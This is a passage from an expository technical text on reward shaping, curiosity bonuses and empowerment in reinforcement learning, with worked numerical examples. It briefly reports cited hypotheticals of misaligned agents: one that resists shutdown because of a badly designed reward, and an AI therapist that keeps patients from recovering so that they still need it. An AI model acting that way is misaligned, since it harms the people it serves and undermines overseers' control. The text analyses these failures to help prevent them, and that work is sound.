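A designer who knew the right values would not need to train the agent, so in practice potentials are estimates, and we need to know what happens when they are wrong. Suppose again that the key doesn't fit and that the second door leads to a coin worth 1, but the designer still uses the potentials 9, 10 and 0. Going to the key room scores 0 and taking the coin scores 1 − 9 = −8, so an agent that considers only the immediate score wrongly chooses the key room. Once there, it loses 1 at every step, for a discounted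 total of −10, so going to the key room is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. An agent that learns the long-run consequences will therefore take the coin, which is better by 1, as it would be without any shaping. The wrong potentials may slow learning, but they don't change what the agent is learning to do.

Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state and update it after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives only the task reward but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, because their tables differ only by the potential Φ(s), which is the same for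 every action in that state.

A potential-based term acts like an initial belief about how good each state is, so experience can correct it. A plain bonus acts like a change to the goal, and more experience won't remove its effect because the agent really does receive the reward. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence between potential-based terms and initial beliefs, which Wiewiora proved for learners that use tables, holds for arbitrary learning rules or neural networks.

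The potential-based form also matters when designers use the advantage itself as the reward. The exact advantage preserves the best policies. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when a learned reward only approximated the advantage. We should expect this, because errors in a potential always cancel along a path, while errors in an estimated advantage may not.

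### Where the guarantee ends

The cancellation leaves one term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears only if the task goes on forever. When an episode ends, the final state's potential stays in the total. Bahrpeyma explains that designers usually deal with this by giving every final state a potential of 0, and that Grześ showed in 2017 that breaking this rule changes what the system learns. Suppose the key room has a window through which the agent can leave with nothing, and the designer mistakenly gives the state outside a potential of 20. With the other potentials at the planner's values, leaving through the window earns 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, while opening the chest earns 0. The agent therefore leaves through the window, and because the episode ends there, no later step subtracts the outside state's potential.

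The theorem also assumes that the potentials stay fixed. Bahrpeyma reports that Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Each step must use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new potential for the state it enters. This matters because designers often want to fade out shaping during training, and the obvious way is to multiply the shaping term by a shrinking weight. Suppose the key room has a potential of 10 and the other states have 0. The agent gets a shaping reward of 9 for entering the key room. If the weight then falls to zero, the agent loses nothing when it leaves, so it has a net gain from the visit. To avoid this, the designer has to put the weight inside the potential, so that the term becomes γ w_new Φ(s′) − w_old Φ(s).

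Bahrpeyma recounts that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn arbitrary advice into a changing potential, and claimed that it preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method could change the best policy. When they corrected it, it lost much of its benefit in the settings they tested.

Even when the theorem applies, shaping may not speed up learning. Bahrpeyma cites Gupta and colleagues, who found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially harms performance. Bahrpeyma also cites Müller and Kudenko, who found that adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory this does not change the best policy. The theorem compares the best possible policies, which real training usually doesn't reach. It also leaves open whether a trained system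 will come to pursue the added term for its own sake.

### Mixing a little value into the reward

Planners' values make ideal potentials, but adding them directly to the reward can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues call this *conflating* reward and value. They measure the degree of conflation with a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1. Apart from rescaling or adding a constant, a conflated reward function is

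(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

When β is close to 0, the conflated reward is almost the same as the true reward, and when β is 1, it equals each state's value under the best policy for the true reward.

One might expect this to be fairly harmless, because the system would earn reward for being in states that people consider promising, and so would tend to complete tasks as a person would. Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that this is not always true. The example has three states:

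- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds only with a small probability, ε, so it usually spends a long time there.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the terminal goal.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. The agent then has to go back to the common state.

The agent tries to maximise its average reward per step, without discounting. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1/1000. A round trip takes about 1,002 steps, nearly all of them in the common state, and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step. This is the best the agent can do. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal and earn −1 per step.

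The instrumental goal has a value of about 99 relative to the common state, because an agent there is about to receive the large reward. If β is 0.02, the conflated reward at the instrumental goal is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99, or about 1. Staying there therefore earns about 1 per step, while a round trip still earns only about 0.1. A reward function made up of 98% true reward and 2% value thus makes the worst policy look like the best one. With these numbers, a β of 0.01 would have been harmless, because staying would have earned roughly nothing.

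Marklund and colleagues prove that no degree of conflation is safe for every version of the example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the conflated reward earns an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In a fixed environment, a small enough amount of conflation does no harm, as with β = 0.01. But a designer who doesn't know exactly how rare the final reward is can't tell in advance how much is too much.

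The theorem applies only to this example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise more widely when an environment has both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but that produce rewards well below average. They leave a more general theorem to future work.

The key and the chest have much the same structure, since the agent can open the chest only once but can stay in the key room forever. Suppose we reward each move with (1 − β) times its task reward plus β times the value of the state it leads to. Staying forever is worth 100β and opening the chest is worth 10 × (1 − β), so the agent stays if β is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 1% is enough. The less the agent discounts the future, the less conflation it takes to make it stay, and the example in the paper doesn't discount at all.

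Designers sometimes conflate means with ends deliberately, by rewarding progress to speed up learning. The conflation can also arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their choices, assuming that they add up the rewards within each clip. But people also think about what will happen next, so they may prefer a clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might dislike them but choose them for her health, and an assistant meant to please her needs to know which.

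Marklund and colleagues model people as choosing between clips by the rewards in each clip plus the value of its last state. They prove that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. In the three-state example, this complete conflation of reward and value leads to the worst policy for almost any M above 1 when ε is small. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. These results depend on the model of how people choose, which they describe as plausible.

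The clearest case in a trained system comes from Ibarz and colleagues, who in 2018 trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn that reward only once, but it can stand at the top of the ladder for any length of time. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as conflation. Their interpretation fits both of their conditions, but they infer it from a video of the agent's behaviour and reward, and they accept that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their definition exactly.

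They also describe how conflation could make a system resist shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the conflated reward gives it credit for steps towards shutting down. The agent might then do best by staying on and repeating those steps forever. It would stay on because of a badly designed reward, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which stays on to win games.

Developers may notice and fix problems caused by a reward bonus. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward when patients resist a compulsion for a short time. It might keep encouraging short periods of resistance and never help patients build up to longer ones, since a cured patient would no longer need it. They agree that a responsible provider would correct this, but note that a different instrumental goal could then cause another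 problem. Fixing each bonus separately doesn't change the underlying structure that causes these problems.

### Making intrinsic rewards safe

Intrinsic rewards raise the same problem. Bahrpeyma notes that widely used bonuses for novelty and prediction error are not potential-based and can change which policy is best. These bonuses usually shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its environment, but he finds no formal guarantee for them. An uncorrected bonus can lead an agent to prefer novelty to finishing its task. We can't simply choose potentials for such a bonus in advance, because it depends on the system's history and on a model that changes during training.

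*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM). According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the agent collects its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts all of them. The method has to scale up the deduction because later rewards count for less.

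The key room shows why this works. Suppose the bonus is 2 per step, and the agent enters the key room, waits there for one step and then opens the chest. It collects 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 in discounted bonuses. A deduction at the third step counts for 0.81 of its size, so the method subtracts 3.8 / 0.81, or about 4.7. The plan is then worth 8.1, the same as without the bonus. Opening the chest at once is still worth 9. An agent that stays until a time limit ends the episode also has all its bonuses deducted, so it gains nothing from them. The bonus can influence what the agent tries while learning, but it can't make one policy better than another overall.

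Forbes (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extends this to *generalized reward matching* (GRM). The designer chooses how much of each bonus to subtract from the agent's reward at each later step. Every bonus must be subtracted in full by the end of the episode, and none can be subtracted before the agent receives it. Forbes proves that GRM covers all potential-based shaping functions. In tests on two simple grid environments, both methods stopped agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. In one of the environments, DoorKey, the agent needs a key to open a door, much as in the running example.

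PBIM and GRM require that episodes end and that no bonus depend on what the agent does later. ADOPS, introduced in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, removes both restrictions by correcting the bonus at every step, using the agent's estimates of how much task reward and how much bonus each action will lead to. If an action looks worse for the task than what the agent would normally do, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to make the action worse overall. If an action looks at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action is not worse overall. In the key room, ADOPS would lower the bonus for staying enough that opening the chest earned more in total.

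| Method | What happens to the bonus | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty or curiosity bonus | The agent keeps it | Nothing | None |
| PBIM | The agent repays it at the end of the episode | The best policies stay the same | Episodes end, and bonuses don't depend on later actions |
| GRM | The agent repays it over time, in full by the end of the episode | The best policies stay the same | As for PBIM |
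| ADOPS | The method corrects it at each step | The best policies stay the same | Training settles on stable policies |

These guarantees concern which policies are best, so a system might still fail to find one. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefits of intrinsic reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a long game that requires a lot of exploration, whereas the earlier corrections did not. In a long episode, PBIM's single deduction comes long after the behaviour that produced the bonuses, which may make it difficult to learn from. ADOPS avoids this delay but relies on the system's estimates of the value of its actions, which are unreliable early in training. Other work uses potentials that depend on what the agent knows as well as where it is.

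Designers can also use advice without changing the reward. Behboudian and colleagues, who found the error in the 2015 method for using advice, proposed an alternative called *policy invariant explicit shaping*. It uses the advice directly when choosing actions and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. Bahrpeyma reports that, under the method's stated conditions, the agent will converge on an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading. Because the advice never enters the reward, the agent gets no extra reward for following it.

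## Curiosity computed by a planner and curiosity added as a bonus

Corrections such as PBIM and ADOPS keep a curiosity bonus from changing which policy is best, but they don't determine how large the bonus should be. A planner provides a standard for its size, because it can compute when information is worth what the agent gives up to get it.

### One test of an unknown option

Suppose an agent has N tries left and chooses between two options on each try. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.4 probability that the unknown option always gives a reward of 1; otherwise, it always gives 0. The agent doesn't discount later rewards.

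A single try of the unknown option settles which kind it is. That try pays 0.4 on average, so it costs 0.1 compared with the known option. The agent can then use the better option for the other N − 1 tries, which will pay on average

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

instead of 0.5. Testing therefore gains 0.2 for each later try:

net gain from testing = 0.2 × (N − 1) − 0.1

The first part, 0.2(N − 1), is the *value of information*, the gain in expected future reward from knowing something. A planner tests the option when N is at least 2. When N is 1, it would learn just as much from the test but couldn't use the result, so it takes the known option.

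The planner's curiosity also depends on the reward from the known option. If the known option gave a reward of 0.9, the test would lose 0.5 and gain only 0.04 for each later try, so testing would be worthwhile only with at least 14 tries in total. If the known option gave a reward of 1, the planner would never test, although the unknown option would be just as novel.

A short-sighted chooser, which takes whatever pays most on the next try, compares 0.4 with 0.5 and never tests the unknown option. To make it value the test as the planner does, a designer has to add a bonus of exactly 0.2(N − 1) to that option. A cruder bonus could produce the same choices here if it were above 0.1 when N is 2 or more and below 0.1 when N is 1, but it would lead to wrong choices for some fees if the test carried one. With ten tries left, the planner would pay any fee below 1.7, and only the exact bonus gives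 the chooser the same limit.

The bonus also has to drop to zero once the agent knows the answer. Suppose N is 10, the unknown option turns out to give no reward, and the designer leaves the bonus in place. With nine tries left the bonus is 1.6, so the agent keeps taking the worthless option until three tries remain and the bonus has fallen to 0.4. By then it has wasted six tries that would have earned 0.5 each on the known option.

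### When a bonus can match the planner exactly

The *knowledge gradient* is a general rule of this kind for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. As Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016) explain in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, it gives each option a score:

score = expected pay now + (tries left after this one) × (expected rise in the best option's average pay after one more observation)

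In the example, the unknown option scores 0.4 + (N − 1) × 0.2, where the second term is an estimate of the option's *learning bonus*. If the tries go on forever with a discount factor of γ, the factor N − 1 (the number of tries left) becomes γ/(1 − γ).

In that endless case, if the options are independent, there is also an exact learning bonus. Each option has a number called the *Gittins index*, which depends only on what the agent knows about that option, and an agent that always picks the option with the highest index maximizes its expected reward. The learning bonus is the index minus the option's expected reward. For a given expected reward, the index falls as evidence builds up, so the bonus shrinks on its own. In this special case, an agent that never looks ahead can behave exactly like the planner.

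The knowledge gradient is easier to compute, but it assumes the agent will learn nothing after the next try. Suppose an option pays either 1 or 0 on each try, the agent's evidence amounts to one success in four tries, and the alternative always pays 0.5. One more success would raise the estimated average to only 2/5, which wouldn't change the agent's choice, so the rule gives the option no learning bonus. But three successes in a row would raise it to 4/7, so with enough tries left the option is worth exploring.

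Edwards and colleagues prove that the rule can even choose an option that has lower expected pay and that the agent already knows more about. Compare an option with one success in three tries and another with one success in four. One failure would lower the first option's estimated success rate to 1/4, equal to the second's, so no single result from it can make the second look better, and its learning bonus is zero. One success would raise the second option's estimate to 2/5, above 1/3, so its bonus is positive. With seven or more tries left, the rule picks the second option.

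### States that include what the agent knows

In most environments, an agent's options aren't independent, because its actions also change its state. The general model for this is the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell use it in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) to explain both curiosity bonuses and ordinary reward shaping.

In this model, a state combines the agent's physical situation with everything it has observed so far. The agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and updates these probabilities with each observation. Making an observation also moves the agent to a new state, and the agent can plan such moves like any others. The key room from the earlier example becomes several states, including one where the agent doesn't know whether the key fits and one where it knows the key doesn't fit. A policy maps everything seen so far to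 an action, so it amounts to a learning algorithm. Under the best policy, the agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

Lidayan and colleagues split V(s, h), the value of being in situation s with knowledge h, into two parts. Let h₀ be the agent's initial knowledge.

value of opportunity = V(s, h₀)

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

The value of opportunity is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. It is high near a goal whose location is known from the start, and low beside an icy cliff. The value of information is what the agent's experience adds to that. Watching television adds none if nothing the agent learns from it can help it earn more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze adds some, because the agent then has less left to search.

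This definition differs slightly from the calculation for the two options. Suppose the planner has used the first of its ten tries for the test. Without the test, it would have expected 0.4 + 8 × 0.7 = 6 from the remaining nine tries. If the test succeeded, the planner expects 9, so the value of information is 3. If the test failed, the planner expects 4.5, so the value of information is −1.5. The average is 0.3, much less than the earlier 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, because 1.8 is the gain over an agent that never finds out, while 0.3 is the gain over one that can still run the test on its next try.

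Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the model with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, which gives it a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush gives 150 per step with a probability of 10%, and otherwise nothing. Each move between the plants gives a reward of −5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Finding food at the bush is worth 150/0.05 = 3,000. If the bush has no food, the caterpillar loses a step, gets −5 for returning and eats the weed from then on, which is worth about 374. The bush is worth 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637 on arrival, and setting out for it is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600.

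So the caterpillar should check the bush, and the same calculation shows that it should do so whenever the chance of food is above about 3%. If it discounts future rewards heavily enough, it no longer has a reason to check, like the planner with one try left. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth 105 and checking only about 100.

Many standard learning algorithms would never check the bush. Lidayan and colleagues model them as *certainty-equivalent*, meaning that they choose the best fixed policy under their present beliefs, as though they would learn nothing more. Going to the bush and staying there is worth 280 on average, and eating the weed is worth 420, so such an algorithm stays put. Its calculation leaves out the option of going back if the bush is empty, although it would in fact go back. Even if it started at the bush, it would value a first bite at about 389 instead of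 637. (The paper prints 369, but its formula gives 389.) Lidayan and colleagues argue that curiosity bonuses are popular because they make up for this missing value.

### What the three main curiosity bonuses measure

A *prediction-error bonus* rewards a system for observations that its model failed to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened next. In practice they use the squared difference between the predicted and actual features of the next observation.

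A *count-based bonus* is larger for things the system has encountered less often. A common form is 1/√n for the nth encounter. Complex images rarely repeat exactly, so designers may use a *pseudo-count*, which they infer from how much a predictor's probability for an observation rises after it sees that observation once more.

An *information-gain bonus* rewards a system for changes in its beliefs about how its environment works. The bonus usually equals the reduction in the system's uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

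To compare these bonuses with the value of information, we can extend the earlier example with two options that pay nothing. One is a screen that shows one of two pictures at random on each try. The other is a face-down card, equally likely to be red or black, that stays face up once the agent turns it over. The card's color doesn't affect any payment.

| | Unknown option, first try | Unknown option, later tries | Random screen | Card |
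|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 0.2(N − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error (average, in bits) | 0.97 | 0 | 1 every time | 1, then 0 |
| Count, 1/√n | 1 | 0.71, 0.58, … | 1, 0.71, 0.58, … | 1, 0.71, 0.58, … |
| Information gain (average, in bits) | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1, then 0 |

Prediction error approximates how much an observation teaches the agent. When nothing in the environment is random, it equals information gain on average, because the agent can be surprised only by what it didn't know. But if a screen shows random pictures, prediction error stays high however long the agent watches, even when it has nothing left to learn.

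A count-based bonus approximates how quickly further evidence becomes less useful, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the error in an average of n independent observations. But the bonus takes no account of what the agent sees, so it continues even after one try has settled the question. Lidayan and colleagues point out that a television with endlessly many different channels would defeat it, because every channel would be new.

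Information gain comes closest, since it gives no reward for watching the screen and falls to zero once the agent has learned the answer. But it rewards turning over the card, which is useless. None of the three bonuses depends on N or on the known option's reward. With a weight of 1, each would lead a short-sighted agent to test the unknown option on its last try.

### The noisy television

The best-known failure of curiosity bonuses is the *noisy television* problem, in which a system rewarded for surprise keeps observing a source of randomness. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a reward in the early 1990s.

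Burda and colleagues explain that even a perfect model of a random event leaves a prediction error equal, on average, to the event's randomness. A system that maximises prediction error will therefore seek out the most random events. The same problem arises with events that look random only because the model is too simple or the system can't see enough.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was for reaching the last room. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room, while agents with an added curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became much slower, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the last room consistently.

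Better planning alone doesn't keep a curious agent from getting stuck on random noise. *AIXIjs* (2017) compares three knowledge-seeking agents that plan using probabilities over possible environments. Each started next to a source of random noise. Two of them sought observations they couldn't predict, and they watched the noise constantly. The third sought changes in its beliefs, and it explored normally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts agents that seek unpredictable observations from working out which environment they are in. All three agents could plan, so the difference lay in what they valued. The two that got stuck valued unpredictability as a final goal, so they had no reason to stop watching.

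*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the underlying mistake as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data can reduce it, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected. The first solution researchers proposed was to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error.

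Progress is hard to measure, however. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports tests in a grid where some cells were predictable and others random. When the reward was raw prediction error, the error of the system's model stalled between 5.5 and 5.9, while an agent that moved at random brought it down to about 2.3. Rewarding the drop in error after each update was also unreliable, because a single update can produce a large drop on any cell, random or not.

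Another remedy is to predict only those features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect. The agent then ignores a television that changes by itself, but not one that it controls with a remote, because its own actions cause the random changes. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports a method that showed no such weakness and visited every state of a 256 × 256 grid containing a noisy television. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one environment and measures how much of the grid the agent covered, not how well it did on a task.

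### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask what the best policy for each bonus would do if training worked perfectly. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, the agent notices if the alarm rings.

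Viteri and colleagues prove that the best policies for prediction error always skip the inspection, whatever the discount factor. The best policies for a count-based bonus also skip it if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. The best policies for information gain always inspect, as long as the agent discounts later rewards. Without discounting, inspecting has no advantage in information gain. An agent that only waits also collects two bits in total, because a long enough silence makes it nearly certain that the alarm won't ring.

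The way a designer measures learning also affects which action a bonus favours. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely environments, which differ in the answers to four yes-or-no questions. One action reveals all four answers at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The first action has the higher information gain, 4 bits to 3. But some bonuses instead add up how far each probability moves. Learning all four answers at once moves the sixteen probabilities by 1.875 in total, while each separate answer moves them by 1, so the second action earns 3. Such a bonus favours the second action, although it teaches the agent less, because the probabilities move further in total when the answers arrive separately.

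These results compare policies by how much the agent learns, not by how useful that information is to it. If the agent's task were to press buttons on the display and the alarm didn't matter, a planner would choose to play. An agent maximizing information gain would inspect instead and be left with a switched-off display.

### Which value each shaping term stands in for

Lidayan and colleagues extend their analysis from curiosity to shaping terms in general. They classify each term by whether it signals the value of information, the value of opportunity or both. Terms that signal the value of opportunity correct a learner's wrong initial guesses about its surroundings by attracting it to situations it undervalues or steering it away from those it overvalues.

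| | Signals the value of information | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attracts to undervalued situations | Bonus for optimistic estimates; reward for completing a subtask for the first time | Closeness to a goal; reaching a subgoal; possession of a ball |
| Warns against overvalued situations | Empowerment; information capture (seeking, then reducing, uncertainty) | Penalties for surprise, for using much information, and for bending a joint too far |
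| Neither | Prediction error; counts; information gain; varied actions; learning distinct skills | – |

Getting closer to a visible goal teaches the agent nothing new, but a reward for doing so supplies knowledge that a planner would already have and a new learner lacks. In a game where the player needs wood to mine a diamond, a bonus for chopping wood for the first time rewards the agent both for learning how to get wood and for moving one step closer to the diamond.

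A penalty for surprise could help a driverless car, because other vehicles that move erratically are dangerous. But Lidayan and colleagues note that the same penalty would make a driverless taxi take needless detours around Times Square, where the advertisements are unpredictable but harmless. In a safe environment, the penalty can teach an agent to avoid surprise by staring at a wall.

The classification shows what each term could be for. Lidayan and colleagues support it with argument and examples, but don't measure how closely each bonus follows the value of information in a given set of environments. That measurement would matter because almost any bonus will match what is valuable in some environment. Prediction error, for example, does so when little is random and most information is useful.

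### Potentials that depend on knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues also extend the theorem of Ng and colleagues, that a shaping term made from differences in potential doesn't change the best policies. Their potential scores everything the agent has observed, h, and not only the state it is in:

F = γ Φ(h after the step) − Φ(h before the step)

They prove that terms of this form leave the best learning algorithm unchanged, meaning the one that earns the most task reward over its whole lifetime, including while it learns. They also prove that no other form guarantees this in every case.

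Designers often care more about the policy that training finally produces. For this, the potential must also never fall and must have an upper limit. It can then rise noticeably only a finite number of times, so the shaping eventually has almost no effect on which policy is best. Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM's practice of deducting every bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned stays useful afterwards.

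The simplest test has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 on every pull. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With a discount factor of 0.9 and k levers tried, pulling an old lever gives a shaping reward of 0.9k − k = −0.1k, and pulling a new one gives 0.9(k + 1) − k = 0.9 − 0.1k. The shaping reward is therefore always 0.9 higher for a new lever, until every lever has been tried and all pulls give the same shaping reward. Agents with this term tried more levers than agents without it and still settled on the right one.

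Lidayan and colleagues also tried a plain bonus for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. An agent that kept changing levers could earn a bonus of 23 or more per step, compared with 10 for the right lever. The agent alternated between the right lever and the others, and earned less task reward.

Their second test used shaping to make agents less curious. They trained neural networks to find the better of two levers in ten pulls, where one lever paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Early in training, the networks switched levers too much. Lidayan and colleagues therefore counted how often a network had pulled the first lever that paid out. When they used this count as a potential, the networks improved faster and still reached the best strategy. When they used it directly as a bonus, the networks stuck too rigidly to that lever. If a lever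 pays on the very first pull, it has a one in ten chance of being the worse one. If it then fails twice, that chance rises to nine in ten, but the bonus still rewards pulling it.

The third test was *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal or has used 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding distance from the valley's lowest point, with ten runs of each:

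| Shaping term | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain bonus for current distance | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the goal |
| Potential based on current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but learning didn't improve |
| Potential based on the greatest distance so far | The car reached the goal sooner and didn't learn to avoid it |

The plain bonus was four times the distance, so it outweighed the loss of 1 per step wherever the distance was above 0.25. Reaching the goal ended both the episode and the bonuses. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the second term may have failed because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to gain speed. The greatest distance so far never falls, so it records what the agent has discovered. But the designers knew that distance in either direction was useful in this valley, so the experiment doesn't show that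 an agent could find such a potential on its own.

Lidayan and colleagues also applied the method to a noisy television in a world of eight states in a row. The reward is at one end, and near the other end the action "watch TV" flips the agent at random between two neighbouring states. With a strong enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward. They then split the bonus into two terms, a potential for unfamiliar states and a potential for the best accuracy that the agent's predictive model had reached on a fixed set of moves. The agent found the reward sooner than without any bonus and kept collecting it. Watching television couldn't keep improving the model's accuracy, so it stopped being attractive.

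### Is a curiosity bonus a stored subgoal?

A curiosity bonus can be seen as a planner's subgoal that the designer has worked out in advance and stored in the reward. The Gittins index supports this view, since its learning bonus makes a short-sighted chooser explore exactly as the planner would. The caterpillar example shows why a learner might need such a bonus, and the lever experiment shows that a suitable one can help.

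The conclusion fails when the information is useless. A prediction-error bonus for watching the random screen, like the plain bonus in the key room, is a reward that experience doesn't correct. The conclusion also fails when the bonus doesn't fade, as with the chooser that spent six tries on an option already known to be worthless.

A bonus that was right at first can become wrong when circumstances change, as the key-room bonus did when the key no longer fitted. The bonus in this example would become wrong if the known option's reward rose to 1.

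The potential-based form makes a bonus more like a stored subgoal, because errors in the potential don't change which learning algorithm is best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead makes the reward partly a function of the agent's current beliefs. Without the potential-based form, a planner maximizing that reward could value certain beliefs for their own sake.

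The method in Ambrogioni's *Knowledge is reward* (2021) comes closest to storing the subgoal itself. It measures the value of the agent's current information and immediately gives the agent all the future reward it can already predict. In the example, an agent that finds, with nine tries left, that the unknown option yields 1 can expect 9 instead of 4.5, so the discovery itself would earn 4.5. The random screen would earn nothing. Ambrogioni reports that agents using the method learned difficult information-gathering tasks on which standard algorithms failed, without any curiosity bonus. Like every Bayes-adaptive method, it needs a prior over the environments the agent might face, and a designer without one still has to guess which information will be useful.

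## Control and survival as subgoals and as rewards

A curiosity bonus usually shrinks as the environment becomes familiar, but a bonus for control doesn't, because a room with many exits still has many exits on the thousandth visit.

### Measuring control in bits

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment with the motto "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Good Othello players follow the same rule when they prefer positions with many available moves.

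The measure treats the agent's actions as a message and its later observation as what arrives at the other end of the line. The *capacity* of a communication channel is the most information it can carry, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations:

empowerment = the largest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of [ information that the later observation gives about the actions ]

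Suppose an agent can turn a light on or off and then sees the light. If it picks each action with equal probability, the light reveals which action it took, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the agent chose one time in ten, seeing the light leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the action on average, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the switch does the opposite half the time, or the agent can't see the light, empowerment is zero.

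The empowerment formula measures what an agent could do, so an agent that always leaves the light on has the same empowerment as one that plays with the switch. The overview *Empowerment* explains that a system that seeks empowerment moves to states where the measure is high, rather than acting out the random choices in the formula. Such a system isn't drawn to a television that changes channel by itself, because the picture carries no information about the system's actions.

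If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. Klyubin and colleagues calculate it for an agent on an endless grid that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. The agent can reach 5 squares in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five steps (5.93 bits).

They then put a box on the grid. A box that won't move blocks some paths, so five-step empowerment falls to as little as 5.86 bits near it. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now choose the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can't see the pushable box, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere. The formula is the same in all these cases, and only the environment and the agent's senses change.

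The designer still has to choose how many steps to count. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent with enough steps can reach any square from any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. *Empowerment* calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

POWER is the best value achievable from a state, averaged over many possible goals. Like empowerment, it does not depend on what the particular agent wants, but it measures how well the agent can expect to do rather than how much it can influence.

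Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of several places and stay there as long as it likes, and we draw each place's reward at random between 0 and 1. With k places, empowerment is log₂ k and POWER is k/(k + 1), the average of the largest reward:

| Places | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 3.17 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 6.63 | 0.99 |

Both measures increase with the number of reachable places. Going from 9 places to 99 more than doubles empowerment but adds only 0.09 to POWER, because the highest of nine rewards is usually already high.

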